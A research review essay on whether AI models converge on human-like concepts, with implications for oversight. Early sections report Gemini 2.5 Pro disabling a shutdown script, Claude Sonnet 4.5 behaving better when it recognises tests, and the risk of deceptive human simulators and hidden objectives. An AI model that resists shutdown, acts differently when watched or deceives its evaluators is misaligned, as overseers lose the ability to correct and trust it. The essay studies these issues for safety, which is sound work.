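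Nanda lists ways to improve behavioural tests, but doesn't claim that the tests are highly reliable. Developers can have a second model read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They can edit that reasoning so that the model appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. They can also ask many copies of a model the same question, without letting them coordinate, and look for inconsistencies, or set traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions.

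How much interpretability adds to behavioural tests depends on whether the two fail in the same cases. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 percent of deceptive models and an interpretability probe catches 70 percent. If their failures are independent, only 6 percent of deceptive models escape both ($0.2\times0.3$). If the probe misses every model that the tests miss, 20 percent escape both, the same as with the tests alone.

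In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a measurable task related to safety and trying the simplest methods first. The team had investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its representations.

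The team's experience with sparse autoencoders also counts against giving legible concepts a central role. The researchers predicted that a classifier built from a few legible features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they were largely wrong. They still found the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

A model that recognises tests is the biggest problem for this view. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent, but the model had become better at noticing tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The behavioural result alone was therefore misleading, and the researchers showed this by locating a concept inside the model. Even the shutdown investigation relied on shared concepts,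 because the researchers could read the model's reasoning in ordinary language. Some commenters on Nanda's post doubt that future models will reason in a form people can read.

Supporters can reply that their view includes interpretability as an aid, and that suppressing one direction falls far short of understanding the model. The DeepMind team points out that sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, still thinks full understanding is worth pursuing, partly because it makes it much easier to tell what is really going on.

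The reply is less convincing for systems like the vault, where a bad outcome looks good to everyone who checks. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways to fool them. Nanda is pessimistic about reliable safeguards of any kind for systems far smarter than people, and mainly wants to catch faults in the powerful systems that come before them.

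### Does convergence make oversight feasible?

Even if the optimists are right that capable networks learn all the concepts people have, oversight could still fail. People may be unable to access the right concept, or the network may not use it in the decision that matters, or may use it to mislead them.

Even when humans and an AI share a vocabulary, it can still be hard to find out what the AI knows. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies a formal model in which every variable in the environment has a unique name and each question refers to a variable by name. In the paper's example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, but the reports don't record it. The developers' feedback on that question can depend only on what they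 observe, not on the sunshine itself.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback given in training is correct. Training may instead produce a human simulator, which gives the answers its evaluators would accept. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and it doesn't cover strategies that examine the system's internals. Shared concepts could make those strategies easier, so convergence may still help oversight, but the result is a reason not to rely on it alone.

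A network may also have a concept without using it in the decisions that matter. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that makes long-range predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. It could still predict what individuals would say, and might need human concepts to do so. An auditor who found those concepts could easily conclude, wrongly, that the AI's plans depended on them. Christiano and colleagues therefore count a fact as something the model knows when a feature tracks the fact and improves the model's performance by doing so. Even this would not show that the feature influenced a particular decision.

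Shared concepts can also help a system deceive people, since it has to represent what they believe and what they would notice. In the vault, a predictor that had learned human concepts would make the direct translator simpler. But if it had also learned how people reason, the human simulator could become simpler too by reusing that knowledge. Convergence would favour honest reports only if it simplified the direct translator more than the human simulator. Sonnet 4.5 shared the human concept of a test, which helped it pass one. Researchers later located that concept in the model and used it to correct the result.

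### Could oversight work without convergence?

Oversight can still work if concepts don't converge. A proof checker can verify every step of a mathematical proof, whatever concepts a system used to find it. People can also learn some unfamiliar concepts, or translate the few facts they need into familiar terms. Unshared concepts are most dangerous when people can't learn them, translate the relevant facts, or check the result directly.

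The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a method for such cases that avoids translation. The method starts from examples in which the diamond appears safe on camera and really is safe. Researchers would look for an explanation, in terms of the network's weights and inputs, of why the predictor expects to see the diamond in these examples. They would then check whether the same explanation applies to each new case.

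Normally the diamond looks the same between frames because the camera keeps receiving light from the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a perfect replica between two frames, the picture stays the same for a different reason. The method could flag this case without anyone finding the network's concept of a diamond or a theft. If a model had answered honestly only to avoid being shut down, the method might also catch it when it began to lie for some other reason.

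ARC doesn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and accepts that finding explanations for large networks may be impossible. An alarm would also show only that something unusual had happened, so people would still have to decide whether it was harmful or a new way of protecting the diamond.

The method also works only if the reference cases are free of the fault. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) suggests that language models may learn to flatter people because flattery affects supervisors' ratings without their noticing. If the reference cases came from that training, flattery would be part of the normal explanation for a high rating, so it would not register as an anomaly.

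## Do independently trained models agree with one another?

Convergence would help overseers only if it covered the distinctions they need to check, so it matters how detailed the agreement is as well as whether it exists. Its cause matters too, because agreement due to shared training data could weaken when the data change.

### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and training images. They grouped the models by how many of a standard set of visual tasks each could do, then computed mutual nearest-neighbour scores within each group. Models that did well on most of the tasks agreed closely with each other, while weaker models varied more.

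They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. They scored agreement by comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. Agreement rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. CLIP, which learns from images and captions together, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but this agreement fell after further training on image classification.

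Chance would give a score of 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning the two kinds of model shared 1.6 of every ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 for unrelated models. The effect is clearly real, but most neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether this gap was noise or a sign of major differences, and much of the later work tries to settle this.

### Why larger networks score higher by chance

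Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. They found two reasons why raw scores can rise with model size even if the models have nothing in common.

The first is width, the number of values in a representation. Suppose two networks produce unrelated random vectors of widths $d_x$ and $d_y$ for $n$ inputs, and every coordinate has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others. Let $\widetilde{C}$ be the table of measured covariances between each coordinate of one network and each coordinate of the other. Its expected squared size is

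$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\widetilde{C}\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

Each accidental covariance is small, but wide networks have many of them, and CKA adds up their squares. For two networks of equal width $d$ that produce pure noise, the chance level of CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With $n = 1{,}024$ inputs, that is 0.16 at a width of 192 and 0.89 at a width of 8,192, about the range of widths in the study. Real representations vary mostly along a few directions, so their chance levels are lower, but wider networks still tend to have higher ones. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on width.

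The second reason is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. If there are $M$ pairs of layers, and chance scores have mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the expected maximum under chance satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}]\le\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, while networks with 40 and 80 layers give 3,200, which makes the second term about 27 percent larger. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the number of independent comparisons is smaller than $M$, but deeper networks still have more chances of a lucky match.

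To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues extend their shuffled baseline to the whole search. They apply each shuffle to every layer of the language model and look for the best pair of layers again. The threshold $\tau$ is usually the 95th percentile of the resulting maxima, and a score $s$ with a maximum of 1 becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

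The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to items close together, and found no alignment after correction. More capable language models matched vision models more closely on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

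Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since two models can give each input the same neighbours without having the same geometry. Comparisons between language models and video models gave the same pattern, although neighbour agreement rose clearly only for the larger video models.

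### Did the correction remove a real trend?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction could have removed the trend in CKA. The threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair with the highest actual score. Suppose a small model has a raw maximum of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has a raw maximum of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the larger model now ranks lower, even though its best layer may have a low chance score of its own.

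This seems to happen in practice. In the first LLaMA family of language models, the correction turned a positive trend with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layer in advance, halfway through the language model or at its end, the trend kept its sign after correction. So it is still unclear whether the overall geometry converges.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests for global agreement differently, by linking all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length for each model, then counting the links that two models share. The overlap generally grew with model capability, which suggests that agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but the growth was much weaker when link lengths also had to match.

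However, the tree score mostly repeats a nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$, so it captures less global structure than it appears to. A shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of those that vision and language models shared. The models also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grows with model size.

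### Ten neighbours in a larger collection

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items. For a single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

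A score of 0.008 is still far above the score expected by chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection this large. But Koepke and colleagues point out that two identical representations would agree at every scale, so a score that starts above chance and then falls sharply indicates partial agreement.

A simple case shows why they also consider the local agreement found by Gröger and colleagues coarse. Suppose 1,100 pictures fall into 100 categories of 11, so each picture has ten others in its category. Two models both place pictures of the same category together but order the pictures within each category independently. With $k=10$, each picture's ten neighbours are the rest of its category in both models, so the score is a perfect 1. Shuffling gives about 0.01, so the score easily passes the correction for chance.

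Now suppose there are 1.1 million pictures in the same 100 categories. Each picture has 10,999 others in its category, and each model independently picks ten of these at random as the nearest. The expected score is 10/10,999, or about 0.001. Looking at the nearest 10,999 pictures instead of ten would bring it back to 1. With $k=10$, the larger collection tests whether the models agree within categories, while the smaller one tested only whether they agreed on the categories themselves.

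Real models are less extreme than this, but their scores follow the same pattern. Ten neighbours is about 1 percent of a collection of 1,024, while 1 percent of a million is 10,000. When Koepke and colleagues always used the nearest 1 percent, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Gröger and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, so their "local agreement" was agreement about the nearest 1 percent.

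Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to this change of scale. That doesn't conflict with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion, since both groups say that a fixed number of neighbours tests finer distinctions in a larger collection. More importantly, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew. One of these pairs was DINOv2 and CLIP, which different developers trained with different objectives. Models can therefore share fine structure, but vision and language models mostly don't share it with each other.

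Koepke and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the decline. It persisted when they reselected the best layers for each collection size, used other models, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of about 500 words. The score fell further when they tested images with several captions each, but they regard this as a limitation of the score rather than evidence about the models.

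Photographs from a thousand labelled categories made it possible to separate coarse structure from fine structure directly. CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of the level between two good vision models. RSA, which takes the full order of distances into account, reached only 51 to 58 percent. With only the three directions of greatest variation in each model, RSA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as the other directions were added.

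One of their results suggests that vision and language models also agree within categories. Within single categories, RSA between vision and language models reached 77 to 85 percent of the level between vision models. So the models partly agree about which photographs of the same breed of dog, for instance, are more alike, at least when a long caption describes each photograph. They can still have few exact neighbours in common, because two models that roughly agree about similarity can disagree about which ten photographs are closest to a given one.

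### Do newer language models still follow the trend?

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether agreement with vision models keeps rising as language models improve. They tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs and extended the 2024 trend line to those that outperformed the original study's strongest model on at least one benchmark. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' scores less accurately than guessing their average. It did somewhat better on two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, where it explained 30 and 49 percent of the variation. On a collection of a million items, the trend disappeared even for the older models when Koepke and colleagues used ten neighbours, but it returned when they used the nearest 1 percent.

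In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (November 2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues replied that the captions explained the result. Wikipedia captions are short and often describe little of what is in the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between score on a general knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with these captions. It was 0.66 with detailed descriptions that people wrote for another set of images, and correcting for chance didn't change it.

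Length alone doesn't explain the difference. When Herbst and colleagues had a language model shorten the descriptions to a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, compared with 0.26 for a set of short machine-written captions. The team concludes that the trend appears only when captions are clean and visually informative. The trend also depends on the ability being measured. Agreement with vision models correlated with performance on science questions (0.73) but not significantly with performance on mathematics problems.

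This is a good answer to the claim that the trend has flattened, but not to the claim that the agreement is coarse. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024 throughout, the scale at which Koepke and colleagues had found stable agreement. Even with better captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

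Some of these pairs scored higher than CLIP's own image and text encoders, although CLIP was trained to match images with captions. A system can evidently learn to do this without giving an image and its caption the same neighbours, so these scores are a poor guide to how easily people could translate between two models.

### Separating noisy captions from real disagreement

Five people describing the same photograph will mention different things, and a language model's representation of one caption reflects the choice of words as well as the scene. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, uses several captions of each scene to separate the two. If variation between captions is unrelated to variation between views of the scene, the observed CKA is a product of three terms:

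$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\times A_{\text{image}}\times A_{\text{text}}$$

$\mathrm{CKA}^{*}$ is the agreement between the average representations of each scene. The two $A$ terms run from 0 to 1 and measure how stable a model's representation is across views or captions of the same scene. For photographs, $A_{\text{image}}$ is 1 because every vision model receives the same picture.

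A small sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had an observed CKA of 0.517 with DINOv2, compared with 0.407 for Pythia-6.9B, a language model about 300 times larger. But the sentence encoder's $A_{\text{text}}$ was 0.796 and Pythia's was 0.606. Dividing each model's CKA by its $A_{\text{text}}$ gives corrected scores of 0.650 for the encoder and 0.672 for Pythia. The encoder's observed CKA was higher only because different wordings of the same content affected it less.

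To test the method, Kutlu used two captions per video clip to predict the agreement after averaging 6, 12 or 18 other captions. The predictions were off by 0.004 or less on average. A similar test on photographs didn't meet the accuracy Kutlu had required in advance, so the corrected scores for photographs are less certain.

After correction, language and vision models disagree more on video than on photographs. The best match for DINOv2 among vision models from other families scored 0.679 on photographs. Three large language models fell short of this by 0.058 on average. Kutlu counts this as inconclusive because the margin of error included 0.05, the threshold set in advance. Pythia fell short by only 0.007. On video, the average shortfall was 0.211, though Kutlu had not planned this analysis in advance. Imperfect captions may therefore account for most of the CKA gap on photographs but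 not on video. CKA mainly reflects broad structure, so this result doesn't show that the fine details match.

Caption noise can also make raw agreement scores rise or fall with model size for reasons that have little to do with convergence. In the BLOOM family of language models, raw agreement with DINOv2 on photographs rose with size, but about two thirds of the rise came from larger models being less sensitive to wording. In the Pythia family, raw agreement fell with size because larger models were more sensitive to wording, while corrected agreement hardly changed.

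The comparison with models of the same kind needs a similar correction. Two language models usually read the same caption, so they can agree about its wording as well as its content. Across pairs of language models, Kutlu found a median CKA of 0.574 when both read the same caption, and 0.193 when they read different captions of the same picture. This probably exaggerates the gap that Koepke and Herbst and their colleagues found between same-kind and mixed pairs. But a gap remains after correction, with a median of 0.865 for two language models, well above any language model's score with DINOv2.

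Averages over a whole collection also hide large differences between images. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rotated the representations of four vision models into a common space and measured how far apart the models placed each image. Alignment between vision and language models was up to twice as high on images where the vision models agreed as on images where they disagreed. The researchers have not yet worked out what the high-agreement images have in common.

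### Translating between models without matched examples

All of these comparisons give both models the same items or matched pairs. If two models organise text in nearly the same way, it should be possible to translate between them using only the overall shapes of their representations, without any matched examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that this works for text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector for uses such as search.

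Their system, vec2vec, learned from a million passages processed by one model and a million different passages processed by another. It converts vectors from each model into a common space and then into the other model's space. Without matched examples, it has no correct translations to learn from, so its training relies on indirect requirements. A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while vec2vec learns to make them harder to distinguish. Translating a vector into the other space and back must return roughly the original, and translation must preserve the similarities between pairs of vectors. When Jha and colleagues removed any one of these requirements, the system almost never found the right match.

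The success rate is how often a translated vector was closer to the other model's vector for the same text than to that model's vector for any other text in the test. The table covers pairs of models built on different underlying networks.

| Test material | Number of candidates | Translations closest to the right vector |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia passages, as in training | 8,192 | 82 to 100% |
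| Tweets | 800 | 53 to 100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1 to 60% |
| Wikipedia passages, to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0 to 72% |

Picking the right passage out of 8,192 requires much finer agreement than sorting passages into topics, so this result is probably the best evidence that separately trained models can share detailed structure. The translated vectors also preserved content. In a small test on company emails, a language model judged that text reconstructed from the vectors revealed information about 80 percent of the emails for some pairs of models.

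The translation worked less well on unfamiliar material. With medical records, which resemble each other much more than random Wikipedia passages do, it reached roughly the right region but not the right record for most pairs of models. Translation to and from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, worked for some models and failed completely for others.

Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models trained on the same type of data with the same objective. Both sets of training passages also came from one collection, so the two models' vectors had similar overall distributions. Training was unstable, so they ran it several times for each pair of models and kept the best result. Translation without matched examples is possible under good conditions, but nobody has shown that it works between, say, an image model and a language model on varied real-world data.

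### What causes the agreement?

Models of the same kind can agree in fine detail, at least on familiar material. Vision and language models agree on broad categories and partly on how items are arranged within them, but there is no good evidence that an item in a large collection has the same closest neighbours in both kinds of model. Researchers know less about what causes this agreement.

Models trained on different data can still agree to some extent. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which researchers joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, with a small trained layer in between. The combined network worked well, even though one of the originals had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places. But the two collections had a good deal in common, since both consisted of photographs that people had taken and labelled.

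The training objective also matters. Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters to give similar vectors to related texts. It agreed with vision models more than language models 660 times its size did. Those larger models had learned to predict the next word, from over 100 times as much text. This result is strong evidence that agreement doesn't depend only on scale.

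Shi and colleagues prove for a simplified case that different objectives can lead to the same neighbours at different distances, which is the pattern that Gröger and colleagues reported. They consider two contrastive learners that receive unlimited data from the same source but use different training objectives. If the first learner places two items at squared distance $D$, the second places them at

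$$g(D)=2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where $t$ is a constant in the process that generates the data. This function always increases with $D$, so both learners rank neighbours in the same order. But with $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 in the first learner become about 1.26 and 1.73 in the second, so the second item is no longer twice as far away. Differences in distance might therefore reflect the choice of objective and not a different understanding of the data. Shi and colleagues add that trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of their predictions, so this is only a possible explanation for real models.

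Architecture may matter as well. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three language models that read text from left to right with FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. The three left-to-right models had higher CKA with each other than with FLAN-T5, and architecture predicted agreement better than developer or training data did. But the neighbour score showed no such division, and four models are too few to separate the effect of architecture from that of their other differences.

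Overlapping training data could explain why models agree, and is the most obvious alternative to the idea that they converge on the structure of the world. Large language models learn from much of the same public text, and image collections come from many of the same websites. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree about broad categories. The paper on architecture also finds that most of its results fit shared statistics in the training data better than a representation independent of architecture, but it treats the question as open.

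The re-analyses can't settle this because they compare existing models, and the overlap between those models' training data is largely unknown. A proper test would require training several models with the same architecture and objective on datasets that overlap to different degrees, then comparing them on material none of them had seen. To test Ramidi and Scharp's explanation that the agreement reflects human experience, some of the datasets would also have to come from sources other than human writing and photography.

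## Do models agree with brains and with human judgements?

Even close agreement between models is weak evidence that their concepts resemble people's, so researchers also compare models with brains and with people's judgements of how similar things are.

### Predicting brain activity from a model

Researchers show the same pictures to a model and to a person or monkey, then test whether the model's representations predict the brain's responses. They mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) in people, which measures changes in blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. They can place electrodes in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing important for recognising objects.

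The prediction uses a fitted linear map. Let $X$ hold the model's representations, with one row per picture, and let $y$ hold the responses of one voxel or electrode. A common method, ridge regression, chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\lVert y-Xw\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights. If a model has more features than there are pictures, the map could fit almost any recording, including its noise, so researchers hold some pictures back and score the map on those. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, fitted a linear map to IT responses on 90 percent of 2,560 pictures and correlated its predictions with the responses to the other 10 percent. They repeated this ten times.

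A neuron's response varies each time an animal sees the same picture, so even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation below 1 with the recorded responses. Researchers estimate the highest correlation this noise permits, called the noise ceiling, and divide the model's raw correlation by it. For example, a raw correlation of 0.42 with a ceiling of 0.70 becomes 0.60.

Studies comparing models with brains or human judgements usually test several layers of the model and report the one that matches best. Which layer that is varies between model designs. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that convolutional networks matched human behaviour best in their final layer, while transformers trained on images with text matched it best in their middle layers.

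### What a flexible map can hide

A linear map can stretch a direction that the model hardly uses. Suppose a model describes each photograph by two numbers. One runs from −10 for indoors to 10 for outdoors, and the other is 0.1 if the photograph contains a face and 0 if not. If a neuron fires 50 times a second for faces and otherwise stays silent, multiplying the second number by 500 predicts its firing perfectly, even though the model's own geometry places an indoor face very close to an indoor clock. The penalty on large weights makes this stretching harder but doesn't rule it out.

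Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, measured how much this flexibility matters. They used fMRI recordings of eight people looking at photographs, from the public Natural Scenes Dataset, and mapped the final layers of four networks onto each person's brain activity. They compared ridge regression with a map restricted to something close to a rotation, which cannot stretch one direction relative to another. They scored each map by how often a photograph's mapped representation was closest to the brain's representation of the same photograph, out of 515 photographs.

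They also mapped people's brain responses onto one another, without using any photograph that two people had both seen. They therefore had to find each rotation from the overall shape of the responses, much as vec2vec does for text models.

| Mapping | Type of map | Right photograph found |
|---|---|---|
| One person's brain to another's | Rotation, no matched photographs | 78% |
| The same, after fitting all eight people to a common space | Rotation, no matched photographs | 82% |
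| Best network to a brain | Near-rotation, matched photographs | 29% |
| Best network to a brain | Ridge regression, matched photographs | 51% |

Guessing would succeed 0.2 percent of the time. DINOv2 succeeded 24 percent of the time, and 51 percent when the map could stretch its representations. The gap between people and networks is probably smaller than it looks in the table, because the researchers processed every person's recordings with the same type of encoder before comparing them. Still, people's visual responses clearly share a detailed geometry, and these networks match it only loosely unless the map can reshape their representations.

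Another limitation, which matters more for oversight, is that the usual test ignores whatever a model has that the brain lacks. It measures only how much of the brain's activity the model can reproduce, so a model that makes every distinction the visual cortex makes, plus ten thousand of its own, could get a perfect score.

### A few dimensions account for most of the match

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, ran the test in the opposite direction, predicting networks from brains. They split each network's representations into principal components, ranked by how much the representations vary along them. The universality of one of these dimensions, $d$, is how well the other $m$ networks typically predict it:

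$$U_d=\mathrm{median}(r_{d,1},\dots,r_{d,m})$$

Here $r_{d,j}$ is the correlation between dimension $d$'s actual values on held-out photographs and the values predicted from network $j$. The dimension's brain similarity is the same correlation with values predicted from a person's brain activity, averaged over eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, using 872 photographs that all of them saw.

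Chen and Bonner studied three sets of trained networks. The networks differed in their random starting weights in one set, their architectures in another and their training tasks in the third. Together they had about 230,000 dimensions. Most dimensions appeared in only one network, and brain activity didn't predict them. A small minority appeared in nearly every network of a set, and brain activity predicted these well. The rank correlation between a dimension's universality and its similarity to brain activity was between 0.61 and 0.68. It fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 when Chen and Bonner controlled for how dimensions ranked by variation, so part of the relationship arises because the most universal dimensions also tend to vary the most.

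Discarding all but a network's ten or even five most universal dimensions typically barely lowered its RSA score with the visual cortex, and the average score for trained networks rose slightly.

Much of this comes from learning. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these reflected features such as broad gradients of brightness and matched the brain much less well. In the trained networks, the 100 most universal dimensions near the output grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports. The similarities between pictures on these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with the similarities between their captions. For the 100 least universal dimensions, the correlation was zero.

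This is good evidence that networks and brains learn something in common, but it also shows that a high RSA score with the brain reflects only a small part of the network. About ten dimensions determine the score, and a network can have thousands. The brain may share some of the others too. Each voxel combines the activity of many neurons, so fMRI could miss fine distinctions that the cortex makes. Adjusting for the reliability of the recordings didn't change the pattern, but no adjustment can recover information the scanner didn't detect.

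The networks in the main analysis also learned from similar images. In a preliminary check, Chen and Bonner compared networks trained separately on objects, complex scenes, faces or places. These networks still shared some dimensions, and the shared dimensions were again the most brain-like.

### What the shared dimensions are about

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked people to interpret the dimensions. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories. For each model they made a table $S$ of how similar it made every pair of photographs, then approximated the table as

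$$S\approx WW^{\top},\qquad W\ge 0$$

$W$ has a row for each photograph and a column for each of 50 dimensions. Every photograph has a weight of zero or more on each dimension, and two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions. This produced 8,100 dimensions across the 162 models.

To measure how widely models shared each dimension, the team matched dimensions one to one between each pair of models. For each dimension, they measured how closely its weights agreed with those of its matches, averaged the results over all the other models and corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model agreed at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions are far from identical across models.

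Online raters looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They judged whether the photographs had an object or idea in common, a visual appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78 percent of the least shared dimensions but 4 percent of the most shared. About 80 percent of the most shared dimensions involved an object or idea, such as animals or food. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of a few networks, found mainly visual properties.

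Models with more widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting monkey IT recordings (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). The team then split each model's dimensions into a more shared and a less shared half. The more shared half was modestly better at predicting people's choices. It was right 42 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the other half and 33 percent for guessing.

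Mahner and colleagues found no reliable link between how shared a model's dimensions were and its size, accuracy, architecture or amount of training data. However, 25 networks trained on single tasks, such as removing noise or estimating depth, scored low as a group. Among four networks that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces alone scored lowest. Sharing may therefore require broad training on everyday pictures, which would fit Ramidi and Scharp's view that networks learn the world as people experience and record it.

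### Why the unshared dimensions matter for auditing

Raters couldn't interpret most of the unshared dimensions, but these contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as the shared ones, so an auditor can't dismiss them as minor. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarity table. The loss had practically no correlation (0.01) with how widely models shared the dimension.

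This matters for auditing because an auditor naturally starts with concepts that people have or that other models are known to use. Nearly all of the dimensions found this way would be easy to name, so the auditor might conclude that people can understand the whole model. But the auditor would have missed much of what determines which inputs the model treats as alike, and a fault could easily be in the missing part. For example, if training accidentally gave one model a hidden objective, other models might have nothing corresponding to it. Comparing the model with the brain would probably not reveal the objective either, if a few universal dimensions determine the score.

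The raters had a grid of pictures and no training, and might have recognised more of the patterns in the unshared dimensions after some study. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate features that a network stores on top of each other, so some of the uninterpretable dimensions may be mixtures of several interpretable features.

The result also doesn't show that these dimensions affect what a model does, because the team removed them from a similarity table, not from a working network.

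Chen and Bonner's results are somewhat more reassuring, since the universal dimensions they found tended to be the ones with the most variation. But even some of the ten largest components of their networks had low universality. The two studies also divide up the representations differently, which affects what share of a model looks familiar.

### Does the match grow as models improve?

If people are already close to the endpoint that Huh and colleagues propose, models should become more like brains as they improve. For several years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex better.

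Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions to find out whether this continues with scale. They fitted one curve to the match with brain recordings and another to the match with behaviour, which compares how models and primates confuse objects with one another. With $C$ as training compute in units of $10^{13}$ operations, the curves are

$$S_{\text{brain}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16},\qquad S_{\text{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

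A score of 1 is the maximum that the data permit. The match with the brain levels off at 0.48, while the match with behaviour keeps rising towards 1. By the fitted curve, halving the remaining gap in behaviour would take $2^{1/0.06}$, or about 100,000, times as much compute. Adding training images helped more than enlarging the networks, and the plateau also appeared in networks trained without labels.

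Some of the shortfall could come from the linear map, since about 2,300 pictures may be too few to fit the map's weights accurately for a large network. That would make the plateau less informative about the networks.

Other studies find that the match gets worse. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks against IT recordings from two monkeys. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, predicted the recordings less well. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the electrodes were in regions that respond strongly to faces, but three public sets of recordings with other pictures showed the same trend.

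A later analysis by Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, places the turning point at about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in neurons' responses. A 2023 network that recognises objects more accurately than people do matched the inferior temporal cortex (IT) no better than a much less accurate network from 2019.

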